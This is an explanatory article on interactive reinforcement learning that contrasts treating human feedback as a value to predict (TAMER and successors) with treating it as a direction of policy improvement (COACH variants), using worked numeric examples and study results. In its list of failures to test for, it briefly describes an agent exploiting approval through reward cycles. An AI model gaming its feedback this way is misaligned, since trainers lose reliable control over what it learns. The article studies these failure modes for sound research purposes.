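# Human Feedback as a Target Value or as a Direction of Improvement

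## What a feedback score can mean to a learner

Interactive reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a person trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by judging what it does. The person, or trainer, watches the agent and gives a judgement by pressing a key, saying "yes" or "no", or moving a slider. Software turns the judgement into a number, and the agent changes its behaviour in response. This method is useful because people who cannot program or even perform a task can often still tell good behaviour from bad. Developers of language models use a related technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers. RLHF became most widely known through the release of ChatGPT, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026).

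A feedback score alone does not determine how the agent should change. Suppose a trainer gives a score of 1 to a robot that has stayed where it was. The 1 could measure the value of staying, on a scale where other actions may be worth more. It could also be an encouragement to stay more often, whatever the robot has learned so far. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) lists interpreting the signal correctly as one of the main challenges in learning from such scores, because each interpretation leads to a different learning method.

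### The agent, its policy and the value of its actions

At each step the agent is in a state, s, and takes an action, a. For a robot, the state might be what its camera shows, and the actions might be "stay" and "forward". For a language model, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text or a whole response. The policy, π, is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. It is usually probabilistic, and π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s.

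In ordinary reinforcement learning a program supplies a number after each action, the reward r, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the next reward once, the one after it twice, and so on. Three quantities describe how well an agent can expect to do:

- The action value Q(s,a) is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.
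- The state value V(s) is the average of the action values in that state, with each action weighted by how often the policy takes it: V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a).
- The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same situation.

Suppose staying has an action value of 10, moving forward has an action value of 6, and the robot stays three times out of four. The state value is then 9, so staying has an advantage of +1 and moving forward has an advantage of −3. If the robot learns to stay every time, the state value rises to 10 and the advantage of staying falls to 0, although its action value is still 10. An advantage therefore depends on the agent's current behavior, and a trainer whose scores follow the advantage will score the same action differently at different stages of training.

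A trainer's score, f, can differ from an ordinary reward even though it looks like one. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), the central theoretical contribution of research on interactive human training is the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary reward. A person can become stricter, lose interest or stop giving scores, while a programmed reward function stays fixed. A person can also look ahead and mark an action down at once for trouble it will cause later, so the agent has less need to add up future scores itself.

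People cannot score everything an agent does, so developers often train a reward model, which learns from human judgments to score new behaviour. In the basic RLHF recipe that Lambert sets out, developers first train a language model to follow users' requests, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. In that last stage the scores come from the reward model instead of a person, but a learning rule still has to turn each score into a change in the policy.

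### Two rules for using the same number

The target-value reading takes feedback to be a number that the learner's prediction should come to equal. (In some methods for language models a quantity computed from the policy itself takes the place of the prediction.) In its barest form the learner keeps one prediction, H, for each action in each state, and after receiving a score it applies the rule

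H ← H + α(f − H)

to the action that the trainer scored. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the prediction moves towards the score. The learner then takes the action with the highest H. This is in essence the rule of TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, a review concerned mainly with feedback taken from brain signals, derive the TAMER update from the squared difference between score and prediction. Each update is a small step that shrinks this difference. When every action has its own separate entry, the step reduces to the formula above.

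Under this rule, once H equals f, another score of f leaves H unchanged. With a constant step size, H is also a running average that favours recent scores. At α = 0.5, the latest score has half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and the one before that an eighth. Knox and Stone point out that an agent that always takes the action with the highest predicted score behaves correctly even if its predictions are inaccurate, as long as they put the actions in the right order.

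The direction reading takes feedback to be a signed weight on a step that makes the judged behaviour more or less likely. The learner keeps no prediction of the score. It has a policy with adjustable parameters, θ, and after an action it applies the rule

θ ← θ + α f ∇log π(a|s).

Moving the parameters in the direction ∇log π(a|s) raises the probability of the action just taken. A positive f moves them in that direction, a negative f moves them in the opposite direction, and an f of larger magnitude makes the step longer. Standard policy-gradient methods have the same form, often with an estimate of the advantage in place of f. The COACH algorithm, introduced in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), uses the trainer's score directly as f.

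The direction rule has no resting point like the target rule's. A learner that receives +1 every time it stays will keep strengthening "stay" indefinitely, although the steps shrink as the probability of staying approaches 1.

A third reading, the evidence reading, treats feedback as a noisy observation from which the learner infers the behaviour that the trainer wants.

The survey by Zhang and colleagues divides these methods differently, separating those that treat feedback as a reward from those that treat it as a value-like quantity. It puts both TAMER and COACH in the second group, since action values and advantages are both forecasts of future outcomes. That grouping is reasonable for classifying methods by the quantity the trainer has in mind, but it hides a difference in how the learner uses the number, which can be large enough to reverse the effect of a reward.

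Both basic rules also assume that each score has already been matched to the right action. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, feedback usually comes about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the action, and a fast robot may have acted many more times by then. TAMER and COACH each have a way to spread a score over recent actions, which the examples below leave out.

### One reward, two results

Suppose a robot has two actions, "stay" and "forward". Its trainer has already rewarded both, giving "stay" a value of 5 and "forward" a value of 3.5. The robot stays, as the trainer wants, and receives a single reward of 1. Let α be 0.5.

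Under the target rule, the prediction for staying was 5 and the score was 1, so the error is −4. The new prediction is 5 + 0.5 × (1 − 5) = 3. Moving forward is still rated 3.5, which is now the highest rating, so the robot moves forward the next time it is in this state.

For the direction rule, let 5 and 3.5 be preferences in a softmax policy, a common way of turning preferences into probabilities. Each action's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its preference:

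π(a) = e^θ(a) / Σ e^θ(b), where the sum runs over all the actions b.

The robot stays with a probability of about 0.82 and moves forward with a probability of about 0.18. For a softmax policy, a step along ∇log π changes the preference for the chosen action in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and the preference for every other action in proportion to minus its own probability. A reward of 1 for staying therefore raises the preference for "stay" by 0.5 × 1 × 0.18, or about 0.09, and lowers the preference for "forward" by the same amount. The probability of staying rises from about 0.82 to about 0.84.

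The trainer approved of staying, and one learner stops staying while the other stays slightly more often. MacGlashan and colleagues produced the same reversal on a physical robot that they had trained with TAMER. Other scores show where each rule draws its line:

| Score for staying | Target rule: new prediction for "stay" ("forward" is at 3.5) | Target rule: next action | Direction rule: new probability of staying (was 0.82) |
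|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | 5.5 | stay | 0.93 |
| +1 | 3 | forward | 0.84 |
| 0 | 2.5 | forward | 0.82 |
| −1 | 2 | forward | 0.79 |

A score's effect changes sign at 0 under the direction rule and at 5, the current prediction, under the target rule. Any score below 5 therefore lowers the value of staying under the target rule. The harm depends on the value of the other action. Here, any score below 2 would have let "forward" overtake "stay". If "forward" had stood at 2.5, one reward of 1 would not have changed the robot's choice, but a second would have lowered "stay" to 2 and reversed it. A trainer who is still watching can easily repair the mistake, since a score of −1 for moving forward would lower that action to 1.25 and make the robot stay again.

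Whether the target rule's answer is right depends on what the trainer meant by the score. If the trainer meant that staying is worth 1 and that earlier scores had been too generous, then 3 is a sensible revision and the robot is right to try the action it rates at 3.5. The answer is wrong if the trainer meant "good, carry on". The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the robot cannot tell from the score alone which meaning the trainer intended.

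### A polite score for a poor action

The direction rule also has a weakness when trainers give small positive scores out of kindness. Suppose a robot has a preference of 1 for a better action and 0 for a poor one. It tries the poor action, and the trainer kindly gives it +0.2.

Under the target rule, the prediction for the poor action rises from 0 to 0.1. Repeating the same faint praise would bring it closer to 0.2 but never above it, so the poor action would correctly stay well below the better action, whose prediction is 1.

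Under the direction rule, the polite score makes the poor action more likely because the score is positive. With a softmax policy, the action's probability rises from about 0.27 to about 0.30. If the trainer repeats this score each time the robot tries the poor action and doesn't comment on the better one, eight such scores are enough to make the poor action slightly more likely than the better one.

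The problem arises because the trainer doesn't score the better action. If the trainer scored every action, giving 1 to the better one and 0.2 to the poor one, the policy would move towards the better action on average because its score is larger, even though each +0.2 would still push towards the poor one. The direction rule can therefore learn from scores that are all positive, but only if the trainer scores good behaviour as reliably as bad.

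### What zero means

Both examples arise from a difference in what zero means. In the direction rule, f multiplies the whole step, so a score of 0 leaves the policy unchanged. Zero is the boundary between encouragement and discouragement, and the learner can treat silence as a zero without a special rule. MacGlashan and colleagues note that sparse feedback is therefore not especially problematic under COACH, though it may slow learning. The slider in their study of human trainers, which ran from −50 to 50 with zero labeled "Do Nothing", also fits this scheme.

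The target rule treats zero like any other value. A score of 0 for staying would pull the prediction from 5 down to 2.5, and the robot would move forward. If the software recorded a 0 whenever the trainer was silent, a trainer who left the room would slowly erase everything the robot had learned. Knox and Stone avoid this by skipping the update when the score is 0, because the trainer may not be paying attention or may have stopped because the agent already performs well. This exception is sensible, but it is an addition to the rule, and it prevents the trainer from reporting a value of exactly zero.

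If a trainer adds 10 to every score, the target learner's predictions all rise by 10, but their order stays the same and so does the learner's behaviour. Under the direction rule, a score of −1, which discouraged an action, becomes +9, which encourages it.

Designers of policy-gradient methods deal with this by subtracting a baseline, a reference level taken away from the feedback before it weights the step:

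θ ← θ + α (f − b) ∇log π(a|s).

Scores above b now encourage the action and scores below it discourage the action. In the polite-trainer example, a baseline of 0.6, halfway between the two scores, would turn +0.2 into −0.4. Zhang and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning*, their course slides at the University of Texas at Austin, allow the baseline to be any number that does not depend on the action. The average of ∇log π over the policy's own choices is Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π, which is 0 because the probabilities always add up to 1. A constant therefore cancels out on average, although it still changes each step and can make learning much noisier or steadier. It cancels only if it is present in every score, which is not the case when a person comments on some actions and ignores others.

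A badly chosen baseline can bring back the problem from the first example. If the robot's designer sets b to 5, perhaps because that was the average of the trainer's earlier scores, the reward of 1 becomes a weight of −4 and the probability of staying drops from 0.82 to about 0.68. The direction rule therefore avoids that reversal only if its baseline matches the score the trainer considers neutral, and trainers differ on what that score is. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers changed the meaning of trainers' silence by changing the instructions, and the agent had to adjust its interpretation to perform well.

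### Three failures to test for

The examples point to failures that can serve as tests of each reading:

- Accidental unlearning happens when feedback meant to approve a behaviour leaves the learner less likely to produce it.
- Exploitation happens when the learner collects approval through behaviour that the trainer did not want, for instance in a positive reward cycle, a loop that earns approval repeatedly without finishing the task.
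- Magnitude miscalibration happens when the size or the zero point of the feedback does not match what the learning rule assumes.

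## The case for treating feedback as a value to predict

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) is the main example of the target-value reading. Knox and Stone (2008) designed it so that people without technical training could teach an agent a task such as the computer game Tetris. The agent gets no reward from the game and relies entirely on its predictions of the trainer's scores. Bahrpeyma therefore classes TAMER as "reward replacement". Lambert counts it among the first methods close to modern RLHF because, like RLHF, it learns a reward model from human judgements.

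### Why a score can stand for long-term value

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent must work out which of its earlier actions led to a delayed reward. In checkers, the reward may stay at 0 until the game ends. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, argue that a human trainer removes most of this problem. A trainer who sees a weak checkers move can give it a low score immediately, even if the agent hasn't lost any pieces yet. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, conclude that a human score resembles an action value more than an ordinary reward, though it is noisy and slightly delayed.

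If a trainer's score is a value to predict, learning from the trainer is ordinary supervised regression, with the state and action as the input and the score as the label. Knox and Stone have the agent look only one step ahead because the trainer's scores already define a policy.

Knox and his co-authors offered these ideas as conjectures and had not tested them directly. The ideas depend heavily on the trainer's judgement. TAMER has no other source of information, so if the trainer misjudges where a move leads, the agent learns that mistake.

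The agent also has to predict the score for an action in a state. When Knox and colleagues tried to predict scores from the state alone, the agent did not learn appreciably. When the prediction includes the action, the trainer only has to score the best action in each state highest, rather than rank every state correctly.

### How TAMER learns from a score

Tetris has far too many boards for a separate entry for each one, so TAMER describes each action by a list of features, x, and predicts the score as a weighted sum, H = w·x. In Tetris the features describe how placing a piece would change the board, for example the heights of the columns and the number of holes. At each time step the program does the following:

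1. It reads the score f that the trainer has given since the last step. If f is 0, it goes straight to step 4.
2. It computes the error, δ = f − w·x, for the action that the trainer has just judged.
3. It adjusts the weights: w ← w + αδx.
4. It computes w·x for every available action and takes the one with the highest result.

Suppose a placement adds two holes, the model predicted a score of 0, and the trainer gives −1. With α = 0.1, the weight on holes falls by 0.2. The model now predicts a lower score for every placement that would add holes, including placements on boards the trainer has never seen.

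The agent tries new actions in response to the trainer's feedback, not at random. When a trainer keeps marking an action down, the action's predicted feedback eventually drops below another's, and the agent tries that one instead. Knox and Stone found this sufficient for their tasks, but they note that it fails for good actions that the trainer doesn't know about.

In Tetris the agent makes less than one placement a second, so trainers can score each one. In faster tasks, each score has to be divided among several recent actions. In Mountain Car, for example, a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to climb out, and it acts about every 150 milliseconds. TAMER is based on the assumption that each score was meant for one recent action, and it gives each candidate a credit, c, equal to the probability that the score was meant for it. The probabilities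 come from an assumed distribution of human reaction times, which for Mountain Car was uniform between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds.

If a key press comes exactly at the end of a step, the latest action gets no credit, because nobody reacts that fast. The three actions before it get credit c of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. TAMER takes the weighted sum of their features, x̄ = Σ c x, and uses x̄ in place of x in the error and the weight update. If each action had its own entry and all the predictions started at 0, a score of +1 with α = 0.5 would raise the three predictions by about 0.13, 0.19 and 0.19. Some of that credit goes to actions the trainer did not mean to score. Knox and Stone expected the harm to be small because each action gets only a small share of the credit.

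### Tetris and Mountain Car

In an experiment by Knox and Stone, nine people trained Tetris agents by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. Four of them had no background in computer science, and none knew anything about the agent's features or learning rule. Each person did two practice runs before a third, recorded run, in which the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines in their third game. One of the faster methods that learned without a trainer cleared 5 lines in its third game and took 120 games to reach 50. Other methods eventually cleared many more lines than the trained agents, including a genetic algorithm that reached 586,103 lines a game after 3,000 games.

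Knox and Stone suspected that the constant step size limited TAMER's performance. They also thought that the features might be expressive enough to represent an excellent policy but not to predict a trainer's scores. The second problem is a drawback of treating feedback as a target value, because the agent only needs to rank actions correctly, but regression also uses the model's limited capacity to predict the size of each score.

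Nineteen people each trained TAMER agents on Mountain Car for three runs of 20 episodes, the first of them for practice. Knox and Stone compared the results with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learns from the task's reward. They tuned one version to do well over 3 episodes and the other over 20. The TAMER agents consistently beat the first version on average. They beat the second for five episodes, after which the two performed about equally well. Agents trained by the five best trainers outperformed both versions, while those trained by the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 episodes.

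The trainer's preparation seems to matter a great deal. In *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Knox, Taylor and Stone had 16 undergraduates teach agents both by scoring them with TAMER and by controlling them to demonstrate the task. Demonstration worked better in Mountain Car and in a pole-balancing task, but the gap almost disappeared when students used TAMER second. Trainers in the earlier Mountain Car study, who had more preparation and high scores to beat, had also come much closer to the demonstration results. The study was too small to settle how much preparation matters.

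These experiments show that people can quickly teach an agent that uses regression to predict their scores. They do not compare this agent with one that treats the same scores as a direction of improvement, so they give no direct evidence that prediction works better.

### No baseline, and a place to stop

Only the order of the predictions matters, so even without a baseline, a strict trainer who gives −1 to the better of two actions and −3 to the worse can teach the same policy as a kind trainer who gives +3 and +1.

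This advantage covers only actions that the trainer has already scored. Until the trainer has scored every available action, the agent's choice also depends on whether a score is above or below the starting prediction. Suppose there are two actions, both predictions start at 0, and the agent tries the worse action first. The kind trainer's +1 raises that action's prediction above the better action's, so the agent repeats it, while the strict trainer's −3 makes the agent switch to the better action immediately.

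Regression also lets learning stop, because a score that matches the prediction leaves the model unchanged. Knox and Stone reported that TAMER was the only Tetris learner of its kind that clearly did not unlearn, while comparable methods fell to less than half their best performance. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one of the authors' own training sessions. Most of the other trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game. The reversal that MacGlashan and colleagues produced on a robot also counts against the claim that TAMER does not unlearn.

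### A trainer whose standards rise

Regression works best when its target doesn't change, but Knox and Stone did not expect a trainer's scores to stay constant. Knox and colleagues describe teaching a dog to jump and touch a circle on a wall. The trainer first rewards the dog for walking to the wall, then only for touching it, then only for touching it higher up. They write that "humans positively reinforce improvement". They also cite Cobot, a software agent in an online text world, which received less feedback over time even though it was learning what its users liked.

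They respond by using a learning method that gives more weight to recent scores, such as one with a constant step size, so that predictions gradually move towards the trainer's new standard.

Recency weighting keeps predictions current for actions the trainer continues to score. Predictions for other actions still reflect the old, more generous standard, so the two groups aren't comparable. A good action can fall below a mediocre one that the trainer praised weeks ago, just as the robot in the earlier example stopped staying after a reward.

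### Using each score many times

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced TAMER's weighted sum with a deep neural network that takes the game screen as its input. Neural networks need many examples but people give few scores, so before any human training began, the researchers trained part of the network to compress two screen images, 51,200 numbers in all, into 100. They also stored all the scores and trained the network on them repeatedly. Trainers gave a score about once every 25 time steps, but the program also updated the network from stored scores every 10 steps.

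The need to reuse labels is a strong argument for treating feedback as a target value. Repeating a label n times under the simple target rule shrinks the error to (1 − α)ⁿ of its original size, whereas repeating a single +1 ten times under the basic direction rule acts like ten separate rewards.

Reusing old scores is a drawback when the trainer's standards change. Warnell and colleagues put no limit on the number of stored scores and sample them at random, so a score from the first minute counts as much as one from the last, apart from the one immediate update each score gets on arrival. This gives up much of the recency weighting that Knox and Stone relied on.

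Deep TAMER also assigns delayed scores to actions differently. Its loss for each recent action is c[H(s,a) − f]², where c is again the probability that the trainer meant that action. Each action's prediction H(s,a) moves towards the full score f, and c only sets how strongly. The delay can now be from 0.2 to 4 seconds, so at about 20 time steps a second, one key press labels roughly 76 steps.

After a 10-minute practice session, nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play the Atari game Bowling. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers. Five people who used the original TAMER on the same screen images got no useful policy, probably because a weighted sum is too simple for raw images. Two leading reinforcement learning methods also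 failed at the game within 15 minutes. Bowling is a single game with few decisions per ball, so these results provide little evidence about harder tasks.

### When the trainer leaves

After a trainer stops giving feedback, a TAMER agent can keep following its predictions, as most of the Tetris agents did from the sixth game onward. An agent that treats feedback as a direction of improvement also keeps its policy, but one that predicts feedback can score behaviour the trainer never saw, which could let it continue to improve.

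In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) found that predicting the trainer's scores was not enough when the scores stopped. Their agent learns two functions, H from the trainer's scores and Q from the task's reward, and takes the action with the highest weighted sum of the two. The weight on H shrinks by 0.01 percent at every step, halving after about 6,900 steps. In a maze and a simulated taxi game, a program stood in for the trainer, giving +1 when the agent moved closer to its goal and −1 otherwise. Some scores came late or not at all, and in one set of tests they stopped after 30 episodes. Deep TAMER, which relies only on predicted scores, then stagnated, while DQN-TAMER kept improving from the task's reward. The simulated trainer never raised its standards, so the tests don't address the problem that most worried Knox and Stone. The researchers also trained a small robot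 car in a real maze from a person's facial expressions, and the car learned well although the software misread about 15 percent of the expressions.

DQN-TAMER keeps the trainer's scores separate from the task's reward until it chooses an action. This fits Knox and Stone's results from combining TAMER with Sarsa(λ) in Mountain Car and pole balancing, where letting the predicted scores influence the choice of action worked better than adding them to the reward.

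*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless adds human scores to the game's reward and trains the agent on the sum with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Trainers hover a mouse over a window to give a continuous score at every step, and the software shifts the scores back by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time. Meanwhile, a second network learns by regression to predict the scores, and after ten minutes it replaces the trainer for another ten.

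GUIDE keeps TAMER's regression but drops the assumption that a score already accounts for future consequences. With its discount factor of 0.99, a score 100 steps ahead still counts for about 37 percent of its value. If trainers look ahead, as Knox and Stone supposed, the learner counts some consequences twice. Summing approval over time also makes reward cycles possible.

Fifty people with no prior training in the tasks took part, far more than in earlier studies of this kind. GUIDE did about as well as the other methods on a bowling game. The two harder games involved finding treasure in a maze and chasing an opponent through one. On these, agents trained by the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests had success rates up to 30 percent higher than the same algorithm achieved without a trainer. Across all 50 trainers, GUIDE's success rate was up to 40 points above that of an improved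 Deep TAMER. GUIDE had more than one advantage in that comparison, since its agents also received the game's reward and its trainers could give finer scores.

The evidence for the network that replaces the trainer is weaker. Zhang, Ji and colleagues show that its predictions look sensible on runs not used in training, but the agent also kept receiving the game's reward, so it is hard to tell how much of the later improvement came from the network. The network also always gives the same score to a given action in a given state, so it cannot represent a trainer whose standards rise.

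### Regression since GUIDE

GUIDE seems to be the last prominent system to fit a model by regression to scores from a person watching live. Its successor, *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), learns from preferences instead. Regression is still common for ratings of recorded behaviour. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) fits ratings by squared error, much as TAMER did. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) adds regression to a method that had sorted ratings into classes, to use the ratings' numerical size.

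Two papers from 2026 also rely on recorded data. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, participants rated a fixed set of clips before any agent trained on the resulting reward models, and *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* uses a recorded dataset of brain signals as feedback. A fixed set of recordings suits regression better than a live session because raters cannot raise their standards in response to an agent that has not started learning, although they may still be inconsistent.

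## The case for treating feedback as a direction

A trainer's rising standards are a problem for regression, but MacGlashan and colleagues consider them normal. In an experiment with a virtual dog, they found that people judged the same step differently depending on the dog's earlier behavior. They designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for such trainers.

### The trainer in place of the critic

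COACH adapts actor-critic methods, in which the actor is the policy and the critic is a learned estimate of value. After each action, the program uses the critic to compute how much better or worse things went than expected. On average, this number equals the advantage. COACH has no critic and uses the trainer's score in place of this number.

The justification comes from the policy gradient theorem. Let ρ be the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from its starting state. The theorem gives the change in the parameters that raises ρ fastest:

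∇ρ = Σ d(s) Σ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a)

The first sum runs over states and the second over actions, and d(s) is a discounted measure of how often the agent visits state s. Nobody could compute these sums for a real robot, but the robot's own behaviour provides samples from them:

1. The robot already visits states in proportion to d(s), so the outer sum is an average over its experience.
2. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the inner sum is the average of Q(s,a) ∇log π(a|s) over the actions the policy chooses.
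3. Each action therefore gives one noisy sample of the gradient, and the learner can apply θ ← θ + α Q(s,a) ∇log π(a|s).
4. Subtracting a quantity v(s) that does not depend on the action changes nothing on average, for the same reason that a constant baseline cancels out.

A score f can therefore replace Q(s,a) whenever its expected value is Q(s,a) − v(s). The trainer is reporting action values if v(s) is 0, and advantages if v(s) is V(s). In both cases the policy converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. The condition applies only to the average score, so a trainer can be erratic as long as the errors average to zero.

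The reason to prefer advantages to action values is how people train, not the theorem. No feedback counts as 0, which is the correct advantage for an action that the agent has fully adopted but usually the wrong action value. Trainers who report advantages can therefore stop commenting once the behaviour is right, instead of having to keep scoring it as they would with action values.

### How praise turns into criticism

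MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate this with a state in which an agent has three actions: a poor one, a middling one and the best one. The agent already behaves perfectly everywhere else. Suppose the three actions have values of 0, 5 and 10. Their advantages depend on what the agent currently does:

| Agent's current habit | State value | Poor action | Middling action | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
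| Almost always the poor action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Poor and best equally often | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Almost always the best action | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

Praise for the best action shrinks from +10 to 0 as the agent adopts it. In the first row, the larger improvement gets the larger score. Feedback on the middling action changes from praise (+5) to criticism (−5), although the action's value stays at 5. A regression learner would have to average those two scores into one prediction, whereas under the direction rule each score is correct for the policy the agent had at the time.

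MacGlashan and colleagues say that these patterns match what animal trainers learn to do. They also point out that once a policy is optimal, every advantage is zero or negative, so a trainer who followed the advantage exactly would never praise the agent.

The trainer cannot see the learner's policy directly and has to estimate it by watching. After only a few attempts, a learner that chooses the best action 60 percent of the time can look much like one that chooses it 90 percent of the time.

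The trainer also has to judge what the agent will do next, since Q(s,a) is defined for an agent that continues with its current policy. A robot's turn towards a doorway, for example, deserves praise if the robot will then drive through, but not if it usually hits the door frame. A trainer who scores the turn as a step in the correct behaviour is no longer reporting the quantity in the theorem, so the convergence guarantee does not apply.

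### Matching a late score to earlier actions

Real-time COACH handles late scores in two ways. The first is a delay, d, which links each score to what the agent was doing d steps earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues set d to 6, or about 0.2 seconds, on a robot that acted every 33 milliseconds.

The second is an eligibility trace, e, a running total of recent policy gradients in which older ones fade. At every step the program updates the trace and then the policy:

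e ← λe + ∇log π(a|s), using the state and action from d steps ago

θ ← θ + α f e

The decay rate λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.95, the action at the chosen delay has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.95 and the one before that about 0.90. These weights can add up to as much as 20, compared with 1 for TAMER's credits for one score, so a single key press can move the policy much further than it would under the basic rule.

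The program can keep several traces and let the trainer choose between them. On the robot, scores of +1 and −1 used λ = 0.95, which halves an action's weight in under half a second. A score of +4 used λ = 0.9999, which takes nearly four minutes to halve it. The +4 button therefore gave stronger praise and also reinforced almost everything the robot had done in a short session, including any mistakes.

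### Deep COACH

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to a neural network that learns from screen images. Trainers could give only −1 or +1, and silence counted as 0. These scores keep the sign of the advantage but not its size. In the first row of the table above, the middling action and the best one would both receive +1, so the feedback would not steer the agent toward the best one until the trainer began to criticize the middling one.

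Like Deep TAMER, Deep COACH first trains part of the network to compress images. For this it uses 10,000 images from an agent acting at random. It also stores feedback for reuse. Each stored item is a window of up to ten steps that ends with a score. The program repeatedly draws 16 windows at random and updates the policy from their traces.

Replaying old feedback suits this interpretation less well than it suits regression, because each score was a comment on an older policy. Deep COACH multiplies each stored gradient by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. This weakens old praise for an action the agent now rarely takes, but it cannot turn the praise into criticism, even if the trainer would now disapprove.

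Two more changes were meant to make the agent easier to train. The agent always takes its most probable action, because random choices would confuse the trainer. The program also rewards the policy for keeping its probabilities nearly equal, so that a few scores are enough to change which action comes first. Both changes have theoretical drawbacks. The policy gradient argument requires the agent to sample its actions, as Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge. Without sampling, a constant added to every score no longer cancels out. The agent also looks certain to the trainer even when its probabilities are nearly equal, which makes its policy harder for the trainer to estimate.

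They tested the method in a room in the game Minecraft, where the agent could move forward, turn left or turn right. One task was to reach a gold block in the middle of the room, and the other was to keep walking clockwise around the edge. Two of the researchers trained the agent, teaching each task in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 scores.

In the first task, Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both reached the block consistently after a few episodes. In the second, Deep COACH learned to patrol, while Deep TAMER went around the room with frequent stops. Both sometimes forgot what they had learned. Deep COACH nearly always recovered after a few more updates, but Deep TAMER never recovered in some runs. Most of the scores that trainers gave Deep COACH on the first task were early criticism, and the trainers gave fewer scores as the agent improved.

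This is one of the few direct comparisons of the two readings, and it favours the direction reading only slightly. The first task had five runs and the second had three, and the trainers knew how the algorithms worked and had tuned the settings informally. The methods also differed in how they assigned credit and in whether they kept the policy's probabilities close together, so the meaning given to the score may not explain the result.

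The original COACH, with a simple linear policy, did badly on both tasks. It sometimes got stuck repeating one action, and no amount of feedback could change it. The researchers suspected that the cause was the mapping from many image features to a few actions. The softmax formula may also have contributed, since a score of −1 has 50 times less effect on an action's preference when the action's probability is 0.99 than when it is 0.5. The direction rule can therefore be slow to correct an action that the policy almost always chooses, which is a good reason to keep the probabilities close together.

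### Telling the agent which way to change

So far, a negative score has meant "less of that" without indicating what to do instead. This is a serious limitation when actions are continuous. A driver told only that a steering angle was bad does not know whether to turn more or less.

Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar developed a method for this problem that is also named COACH, here short for Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans. It is unrelated to the actor-critic method. The trainer says "more" or "less", which the program records as h = +1 or −1, and silence is h = 0. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) gives the steps. The policy computes an action as a weighted sum of features, θ·φ(s), and a second weighted sum, H(s) = ψ·φ(s), predicts the trainer's advice. After each correction the program applies three formulas:

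ψ ← ψ + β(h − H)φ(s)

α = |H| + c

θ ← θ + α h e φ(s)

Here β is the learning rate for the predictions, e is a fixed correction size that the designer chooses, and c keeps the step from falling to zero. Suppose a car steers at 0.20, the only feature equals 1, β is 0.5, and e and c are both 0.1. H starts at 0, and the program updates it before computing each step. The first "more" raises H to 0.5 and the steering to 0.26. A second raises H to 0.75 and the steering to 0.345. If the trainer then says "less", H drops to about −0.13 and the steering falls to about 0.32. A reversal thus produces a smaller step than repeated advice in one direction, which is sensible because a reversal suggests that the action is already close to right.

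This method uses both readings. Regression predicts the trainer's advice, but the prediction sets only the length of the step, and the latest advice always sets its direction. The trainer does not need to know the policy, because "more" refers to an action that the trainer has just seen.

### When a direction becomes a target

D-COACH, a version of COACH for neural networks, replaces the model of the trainer with a store of past corrections. It turns each correction into a label, y = a + he, and trains the policy on it by regression (Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues, 2019, *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*). If a car is steering at 0.20 and e is 0.10, "more" becomes a target of 0.30.

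At first this makes no difference, since moving from 0.20 towards 0.30 is a step in the direction the trainer asked for. But suppose that after further corrections the car steers at 0.50, as the trainer wants. If the program then replays the first correction, it pulls the steering back towards the stored label of 0.30, which is the opposite of the direction the trainer asked for.

The method can still work well when training is short. Ten people used arrow keys to train it on a car-racing game and a simulated driving robot, in 20-minute sessions. Compared with an earlier version that needed demonstrations beforehand, an improved version cut teaching time by about 45 percent on the game and more than 80 percent on the simulated robot. An experienced teacher also trained a real driving robot from scratch in six minutes. The method stored at most 1,000 corrections, so it eventually discarded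 the oldest ones.

Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2025), in *From Action Labels to Sets*, argue that the problem comes from treating the label as exact. Their method, CLIC, uses a correction to define a set of acceptable actions. In the steering example, the set could be every angle above 0.25, since those angles are closer to 0.30 than to 0.20. An angle of 0.50 is in the set, so replaying the old correction does no harm.

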